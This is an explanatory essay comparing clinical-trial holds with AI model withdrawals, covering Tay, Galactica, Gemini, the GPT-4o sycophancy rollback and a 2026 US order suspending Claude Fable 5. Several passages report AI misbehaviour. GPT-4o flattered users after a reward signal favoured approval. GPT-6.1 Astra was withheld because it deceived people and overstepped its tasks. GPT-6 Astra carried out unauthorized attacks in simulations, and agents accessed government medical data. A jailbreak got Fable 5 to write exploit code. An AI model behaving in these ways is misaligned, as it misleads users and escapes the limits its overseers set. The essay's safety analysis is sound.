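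The Rennes committee concluded that BIA 10-2474 did not count as a higher-risk drug under the guideline, so Bial was entitled to use the older method. A lower starting dose would have made little difference. The first volunteers took 0.25 mg, about one four-hundredth of the dose that the animal studies suggested was safe. Even that blocked around half of the enzyme's activity, but it did no harm. The injuries came at a daily dose 200 times as high. The committee complained that the guideline's only advice on raising doses was to proceed "with caution" and take account of risks found in earlier studies.

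A written stopping rule sets out in advance which events will halt dosing, so that staff don't have to decide while a volunteer is sick and the diagnosis is uncertain. The Rennes protocol had one, but it required a stop only if four of the eight volunteers in a group had severe reactions. Two of the eight were on placebo, so in practice four of the six people taking the drug would have had to react severely, and one man's hospitalization did not require a stop. A rule that paused dosing after any serious illness would have prevented the sixth dose on January 11. It would also interrupt some trials for illnesses unrelated to the drug, but a sponsor can resume a paused trial once doctors have found another cause.

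The French government inspectorate IGAS (2016) did not fault the conditions under which the medicines agency had authorized the trial. The health minister accepted that the agency had followed the rules but said they needed strengthening, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Après Rennes, Marisol Touraine renforce la sécurité des volontaires aux essais*. She had already announced that, after a serious unexpected reaction, investigators would have to ask the remaining participants for consent again.

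The committee wanted investigators to adjust later doses according to what the drug had done in earlier volunteers, to have results from the dose immediately below before raising it, and to use smaller increases near the top of the dose range. The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in 2017, partly to cover trials like the one in Rennes, which combine single doses, repeated doses and other studies under one protocol. The 2007 version had focused on whether a drug was unusually risky to begin with. The Rennes trial showed that a drug with an ordinary risk assessment could become dangerous partway through a trial.

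### Widening access to an AI model in steps

AI companies face a similar choice between releasing a model to everyone at once and starting with a few users. Claude Fable 5 was on general release within days. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it initially limited access to businesses. OpenAI said the model was its first to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity capability (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

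OpenAI phased its release mainly to give businesses time to fix weaknesses in their software, whereas investigators dose one sentinel volunteer first to spare others the risk. A phased release can also protect later users, because fewer people are exposed if something goes wrong early. How much warning it gives depends on who goes first. Dosing any one of the six men in London first could have revealed the danger of TGN1412, since they all reacted in the same way. But businesses repairing their own software are unlikely to reveal what a criminal, or a teenager in distress, would do with the same model.

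## How companies have pulled AI models

A new model's first users may not run into its faults, and the company then has to correct a model that everyone is using. If the company hosts the model, it can do this without the users' help by changing the instructions the model receives, choosing which version users get, or refusing requests altogether.

### What a provider can change

Editing the system prompt is usually the quickest step, but the new instructions can only discourage unwanted behavior the model learned in training, not remove it. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, described system prompts as too blunt to control subtle behavior such as disagreeing gracefully, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

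A provider can also switch off a single feature and leave the rest running. This works well when the fault is confined to that feature, such as generating images of people, but it doesn't help when the fault is in the model's manner, which affects every conversation.

A rollback removes the faulty version, but users also lose its improvements and get back any flaws in the older one. If the company has no suitable older version, it can close access to the model entirely.

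O'Brien and colleagues arranged measures like these into a graded list in 2023. The first three groups restrict who can use a model, how much they can use it and what it can do. For example, a company might limit access to a list of trusted users, cap the number of applications that run on the model, shorten the text it can take into account or restrict its ability to act alone. The fourth group restricts what people may use it for. The last group, shutdown, ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it, and includes a ban on its return until independent reviewers approve.

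They expected companies to combine these measures. In one of their invented cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and journalists then discover that people are using the model in a campaign to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old limit but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. Other customers lose some capacity for several months while the company tracks down the culprits, but nobody loses access entirely.

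Much of the plan concerns preparation. Before anything goes wrong, a company should decide what evidence would trigger a restriction, who has the authority to order one, and what customers in safety-critical fields would use instead. If someone used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, for example, the company might move everyone except safety-critical users to the previous generation. O'Brien and colleagues suggested automatic restrictions for harms that develop too fast for people to intervene. They also considered giving several parties the power to stop a model, citing the COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which either the company or an independent safety board could call a pause.

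*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the main categories and adds that they depend on preset thresholds and continuous monitoring. Both papers focus mainly on severe dangers such as biological weapons, but companies pulled Tay, Galactica, Gemini's pictures of people and the GPT-4o update for more ordinary reasons.

### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit introduced the chatbot Tay on March 23, 2016 (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay imitated a good-natured young American woman on Twitter, where anyone could read its posts. Within hours it was repeating racially and politically charged remarks, and it eventually produced its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

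Microsoft took the bot down within 16 hours. On Thursday a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to provoke inappropriate replies. The next day Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologized for the tweets.

Microsoft removed Tay entirely and left its other services running. Tay was a new experiment, so Microsoft had no earlier public version to restore. Stopping Tay from repeating what users wrote would have solved only part of the problem, because Tay had also begun to write offensive messages of its own.

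### Galactica, November 2022

Meta built Galactica to help scientists. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta advertised it as a tool that could summarize research, solve math problems and write encyclopedia articles. The public demo opened on November 15, 2022, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022).

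Within hours, scientists were sharing biased and incorrect results from Meta's model on social media, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* (2022). Michael Black, who directs a Max Planck institute in Germany, tried the demo and warned that its wrong answers sounded authoritative. Some credited real researchers with papers that do not exist. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, noticed that searches for "queer theory," "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of automatic filters. Filtering is one of the milder measures on O'Brien and colleagues' list, but here it drew further criticism.

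Meta took down its Galactica demo early on Thursday, November 17, and called this a pause, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible*. The models stayed available to researchers. Many accounts say the demo lasted three days, which is right counting both the first and last days. It was up for closer to two days, the figure in *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*.

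In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, the project's research leader, Ross Taylor, later admitted that the team had released a base model "without checks." A base model has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to answer people. The team of about eight was overstretched and wanted to find out what scientists would ask. It had put four warnings about false answers on the demo and had assumed that people would use it in good faith.

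Taylor told Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that the team had also turned up the randomness of the demo's word choices, which improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. Meta could presumably have turned the setting down and kept the demo open. Taylor doubted that even a better model would have saved the demo, because many people still distrusted Meta over the 2016 US election. He was defending his own project, but the complaints did go well beyond references.

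It's still unclear who at Meta decided to remove the Galactica demo. Joelle Pineau, the company's vice president for AI research, said Meta removed it to keep people from being misled into using Galactica, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Taylor hinted at another story behind the removal but wasn't sure he was free to tell it.

### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

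Google added image generation to its Bard chatbot on February 1, 2024 (Google, *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features*, 2024), and renamed the chatbot Gemini that month. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that social media users began pointing out on February 21 that the chatbot drew historical figures, including the US Founding Fathers, as people of color. Elon Musk and the New York Post joined in.

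Google admitted the same day that Gemini was "missing the mark," and on Thursday it announced a pause, according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024). The pause covered only images of people, and the rest of the chatbot kept working. Android Central's *Google halts AI image generation on Gemini following backlash* (2024) reported that users could still request images of animals and other subjects.

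The next day, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce players of one ethnicity. But it had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests. Google promised extensive testing before turning the feature back on.

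Google's stop was the narrowest of the four because the fault affected one kind of picture, and the app could refuse to make those pictures without changing anything else. The stop also blocked some acceptable images, such as those of modern office workers, which had nothing to do with the Founding Fathers.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model too flattering, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. The update had been tested more than Galactica, and some OpenAI staff had been uneasy about it before release.

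The trouble probably began in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI combines several ratings, which it calls reward signals, for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal strongly affects how the finished model behaves.

For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal could reward agreement for its own sake. OpenAI believed that this change, combined with others involving fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff assessed it separately.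 OpenAI published this explanation a week after the release and called it an early assessment.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers had made many versions of the update. Some users were given a handful of versions that had the best scores for intelligence and safety. The clear winner was a version staff called HH, whose answers users preferred and which made them more likely to come back the next day. The report draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

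That result was misleading because the test treated users' approval as a measure of quality, which favors a more flattering model if people enjoy flattery. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, guessed that flattering answers had won side-by-side comparisons but became unbearable once people saw them everywhere (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). This would explain why the small trial went well and the full release went badly. A trial that also measured whether the model gave good advice might have caught the problem.

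The other tests looked good too, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited flattery, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Ten days before the release, OpenAI had also dropped "mass manipulation" from the risks it assessed before deployment, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* noted. However, a test for that risk could easily have missed a chatbot that was just too nice to people.

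The warning came from staff who tried HH by hand. OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but said nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. However, three employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. If the three employees are right, the company had a much more specific warning than it described publicly.

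OpenAI launched the model because its test scores were good, despite its testers' impressions that something was wrong. The company later called the launch "the wrong call." The newsletter Interconnects described the testing as fairly extensive, with something like hundreds of signals to check, and noted that relying on personal impressions feels risky when it is hard to say what is wrong with a model. That helps explain the decision, but the good scores were weak evidence against the testers' impressions, which concerned a fault that OpenAI had no test for.

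### From a new prompt to a full rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained right away. When someone mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. It encouraged a person who claimed to be a god and a prophet, and it praised the clarity of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. These examples spread partly because they were funny, but the last two showed how the model might respond to someone who was really ill.

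OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring early use and user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt. Willison (2025) published both versions, which another user had extracted from ChatGPT, in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

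OpenAI later said that the old wording had not caused the problem, although an employee had at first suggested that the prompt was responsible. The company described the new prompt as a stopgap until the rollback. It said the edit reduced much of the harm but did not publish a measurement.

OpenAI began the rollback on Monday, April 28, and spread it over about a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the older version first, and everyone had it by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback was complete about two days after OpenAI decided on it that Sunday, while a US drug sponsor has up to five working days to stop a trial after deciding to do so.

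The older version, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, had a similar fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than its predecessors. OpenAI publicly described the restored version as more balanced, which may well have been true compared with HH, but users still had a model that OpenAI itself considered too flattering. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

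O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. Their list also includes withdrawing one or more earlier versions, in case returning to the previous one does not solve the problem. OpenAI could have gone back further, but ChatGPT would then have been worse for people who used it for code or calculations. Jang said some users also liked the livelier personality, especially for brainstorming.

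Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even based on testers' impressions when the numbers looked good. Under that rule, the doubts about HH could have been enough to stop the update before most users saw it.

### Who noticed the problem

In all four cases, the company itself decided to stop after outsiders complained in public. Twitter users drew out Tay's worst messages, scientists caught Galactica's false references, and social media users found the faults in Gemini and the new GPT-4o. News coverage added to the pressure, most clearly on Google. None of the companies reported acting because of a planned safety check.

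GPT-4o fits this pattern less closely than the others. OpenAI's testers had noticed some sign of the problem before the public did, and the company was watching for trouble after the release, but it did not act on what the testers had noticed until users complained.

Readers also can't tell from these cases how often internal checks work, since outsiders seldom hear of a cancelled launch. Public pullbacks therefore mostly involve faults that the checks missed or that managers decided to accept.

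Relying on the public to report faults can be reasonable. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that companies monitor user reports and news stories. But outsiders are best at finding faults that fit in a screenshot, as all four of these did. Harm in a long private conversation is much harder for them to see. In March 2025, weeks before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI was then checking conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but not for signs of psychological distress.

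The time from release to stop depends on both how soon people notice a fault and how fast the company reacts. Google took three weeks and Microsoft took 16 hours, but Google announced its pause only a day after the complaints that Morris described. In the table, GPT-4o's days are counted from April 25, when the update had reached all users.

| Model or feature | Released | First public signs of trouble | Stopped | Release to stop |
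|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | March 23, 2016 | Within hours | By March 24 | Within 16 hours |
| Galactica demo | November 15, 2022 | Within hours | Early on November 17 | About 2 days |
| Gemini's pictures of people | February 1, 2024 | February 21 | February 22 | 21 days |
| GPT-4o update, new system prompt | April 25, 2025 | Almost at once | Late on April 27 | About 2 days |
| GPT-4o update, full rollback | April 25, 2025 | Almost at once | Late on April 29 | About 4 days |

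## Who can order an AI model withdrawn

Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI each decided to pull a model or feature under pressure from public complaints. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to cut off Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Of all AI withdrawals so far, that one is the closest to a clinical hold.

### How the US government suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, June 9. It considered their shared underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so it protected Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch, according to people close to the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

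Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that Jassy told Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

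The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic left them up, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a license to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

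The order also covered foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's account on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He also said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order "reluctantly" when Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Lutnick's letter also cited a risk that military intelligence services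 in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that rival models did not pose the same threat because none had reached Mythos's level.

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. It argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so stopping every model that had one narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases in the industry.

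Anthropic had a stake in these results, and its first statement, on June 12, left out the demonstration code. But outside experts supported its main point. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

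A regulator can reasonably act on a single finding, as the FDA did over the brain tumor in Regenxbio's trial. However, the tumor was an example of the harm the FDA feared. Amazon's jailbreak was a weaker warning if it gave users nothing they could not already get from an older model.

The government may have had better evidence that it did not publish. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. But the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control office, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce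 Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global 2026). According to Anthropic, researchers at the same center tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. WNYC covered a judge's later ruling on those measures in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the June order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly treated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. There was also a less personal source of distrust. According to The Washington Post, Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organizations beyond a government-approved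 list, and the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have prompted the order without being its only cause.

### The order beside a clinical hold

The suspension order and a clinical hold have similar immediate effects. They differ mostly in the rules that officials have to follow.

The first difference is the legal basis. The FDA applies rules written for drug trials. Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. He also used a rule on "is informed" letters, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls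 Directive”* (2026).

The Commerce Department had never treated use of a hosted model as an export. Users of such a model get its answers but never receive its weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argued that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that models with dangerous abilities are exactly what they are meant to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. But he wrote that on June 15, the day before Bloomberg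 published Lutnick's letter. The letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers, which weakens the theory that the answers are controlled technology.

The government could also argue that foreign companies might copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive, because the same export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

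The two procedures differ less on prior discussion than Anthropic's complaints suggest. The FDA normally talks to sponsors before imposing a hold, and it said in older guidance that these discussions can resolve most potential holds. Officials also talked to Anthropic for hours before sending the letter, and the company already knew about the jailbreak from Amazon. But Anthropic says it got no explanation of why the government considered the jailbreak a threat to national security. Security experts told the Financial Times that a repair would take weeks, so the 90-minute deadline left withdrawal as the only way to comply.

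Lutnick's written reasons named a category of risk but gave no facts showing that the models posed it, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him for the technical evaluations behind the order, the date officials first raised concerns, and the criteria for lifting the order (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A drug company would normally learn the criteria for lifting a hold from its hold letter.

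The order's scope was a poor match for the danger. A partial hold covers only the work at fault, but this order restricted access by nationality, because export controls work that way. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that the order also kept allied governments from using the models for cyberdefense. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees too, so it could have kept some researchers from working on the model they needed to repair. Under a clinical hold, doctors can't give the drug to people, but the sponsor's scientists can keep studying it in the laboratory.

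Anthropic also had no equivalent of a drug sponsor's appeal or the FDA's deadline for replying. Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls in the June 30 letter that lifted them, and offered no notice, hearing or appeal if he did, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

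Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order thrown out. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion, notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the company dropped its case once access returned. The suit therefore never settled whether the order was lawful. Kessler has told Congress that AI companies now know the government has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

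### Italy's order against ChatGPT and the blocks on Grok

Italy had stopped an AI service three years earlier under privacy law. On March 31, 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT, had not properly informed the people concerned and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

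The Italian order was closer in procedure to a clinical hold than the American order was. The Garante published its reasons and, in mid-April, a list of changes that OpenAI had to make, most by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data and an age check. But the Garante was acting to protect personal data, and it would have had little power to act against a model that helped hackers but respected privacy.

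In January 2026, Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualized pictures of women and children without their consent. Malaysia blocked it a day later, and the Philippines did so the following week. All three had restored access by early February, after the company promised or introduced safeguards.

These were blocks on a country's own networks, which a government can impose without the provider's cooperation. Grok kept running everywhere else, and a determined user could get around the block by routing traffic through another country. The US government had much greater reach over Fable 5 because it had legal power over the company that ran it. British hospitals and companies lost access because of a decision that no British official had made. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that if others control a country's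 infrastructure, they can unplug it.

### The European Union's power over models

The European Union's AI Act specifically allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. According to the Commission, its AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

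The Act also lets officials gather evidence first. They can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Before requesting a measure, they may choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider, whereas the FDA normally has to talk to the sponsor.

The law, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 93*, lets officials require a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition of its own, although every measure must be "necessary and appropriate." In practice, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use formal powers if the discussions fail. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes withdrawal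 and recall as steps for serious cases.

This arrangement would give a company more warning than Anthropic had and evidence it could dispute, but it may be too slow for a fault that spreads in hours. The AI Office would also usually act after release, since the Act doesn't require companies to get a license before launching a general-purpose model.

### Proposals in the US Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that lets the government halt an AI model because it is dangerous. President Trump's executive order of June 2, ten days before the suspension, created a voluntary arrangement in which companies can give officials up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

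The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use of restricted American technology. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Its supporters evidently thought the department needed this power, which makes it harder to argue that Lutnick already had it. The bill would cover only foreign users, so officials could not use it to protect Americans from a harmful chatbot.

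The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is closer to the drug model. It would prohibit companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It has not become law.

Days before he received Lutnick's letter, Amodei published an essay calling for the government to have the power to block a model's release when outside assessors found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's objection in June was therefore to the way the government had acted. The company said it wanted such a power to come from a statute, with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

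### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can also stop a model before releasing it. On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive people and to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

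OpenAI's cancellation of the model before release most closely resembles a sponsor cancelling a drug trial before the first dose. No customers relied on the model yet, and there was no public harm to undo. OpenAI had, by contrast, released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. The cancellation followed pauses in OpenAI's training of new models. OpenAI said it would use the same base model to build later versions of GPT-6.

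Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company earns money by having the best model on sale, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI resisted that pressure, a competitor trying to catch up might not. Jackson also doubted OpenAI's openness, because the company had reportedly taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had got into government medical data.

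Outsiders have few ways to check how a company decides which models to release. On the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models. OpenAI may have had good reasons for selling one model and withholding the other, but it didn't need anyone else's approval. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the cancellation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* and said such choices need independent oversight.

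One reader replied to Jackson that only the creator of a model can decide not to release it. The reader has a point, since hardly anyone wants the government to force a company to release something it considers unsafe. A stronger reply is that officials can also be wrong. The Fable 5 order relied on disputed evidence, followed no published standard, and came from an administration already in conflict with the company. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, warns of another danger, regulatory capture, in which established companies influence the rules so that they allow few models other than their own.

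Both replies are good reasons for a company to keep the right to refuse a release, but weaker reasons for letting it alone decide to go ahead. Under drug law, a sponsor can end its trial whenever it likes, and the FDA can stop one that the sponsor wants to continue. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could still have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on its own, and a regulator could have intervened only if the company had chosen to release it. Officials would sometimes hold back a safe model. A duty to give evidence and a quick appeal would reduce that problem, but Anthropic had neither in June.

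## How long harm takes to show

Officials sometimes act on a suspicion or a test result before anyone has detected harm from a drug trial or an AI model, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. But once a product has passed its tests and is in use, the first evidence of trouble is often an injured person, and by then others may have had the same exposure.

Harm is detected once the injury becomes visible and somebody connects it with the product. In London both happened quickly, because the volunteers fell ill within about 90 minutes of their infusions, in a unit staffed by doctors. When symptoms take longer to appear, there are usually other possible explanations for them by then.

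### What a trial without injuries can rule out

If *n* people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular injury, the drug may still cause it, because the group may have been lucky. If the risk per person is *p*, the chance that nobody is injured is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so researchers treat 3/*n* as the upper limit of the risk, with 95% confidence. They call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for groups of more than 30.

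For a trial of 3,000 people with no injuries, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, so the trial can't rule out a risk that high. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000, about three in four trials of that size would have no cases, yet the drug would injure 100 of every million people who took it. The limits are much higher in phase 1. If 80 people take a drug without injury, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 27.

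The rule also covers only the period of observation, so following 3,000 people for a month without seeing harm is no evidence about harm in the third month.

The rule doesn't apply to injuries that also occur without the drug, as many do. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, was designed to follow 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the researchers could have put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a group even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of patients who had not received it. Heart attacks among people taking the painkiller rofecoxib posed the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

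### How many people a delay exposes

A simple multiplication gives a rough idea of what slow detection costs:

people harmed = people newly exposed per day × days until detection × risk per person

The table applies the calculation to a small phase 1 trial and to a chatbot with 500 million weekly users over four days, roughly as in the GPT-4o case. The risks and daily numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration. For the chatbot, one-seventh of the weekly users are assumed to encounter the new version each day.

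| | Phase 1 trial | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exposed per day (assumed) | 2 | 71 million |
| Days until detection | 4 | 4 |
| People exposed | 8 | 286 million |
| Risk per person (assumed) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected number harmed | 0.8 | 286 |

The chatbot's assumed risk is 100,000 times smaller than the drug's, but the chatbot harms more than 350 times as many people. Releasing it to 1% of users first would reduce the expected number of people harmed to about three, provided the harm showed up before the full release.

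The multiplication leaves out two things that matter for slow harms. The first is that, with a drug like the one in Rennes, every extra day also adds to the dose of people who have already started. The second is injuries that appear after the day of detection. If an injury takes nine weeks to appear, everyone who began treatment in the nine weeks before the first case may already have it.

### Fialuridine, 1993

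Fialuridine was an experimental drug for hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. In March 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a trial in which patients were to take it for 24 weeks. Ten of the fifteen participants had started by the end of April.

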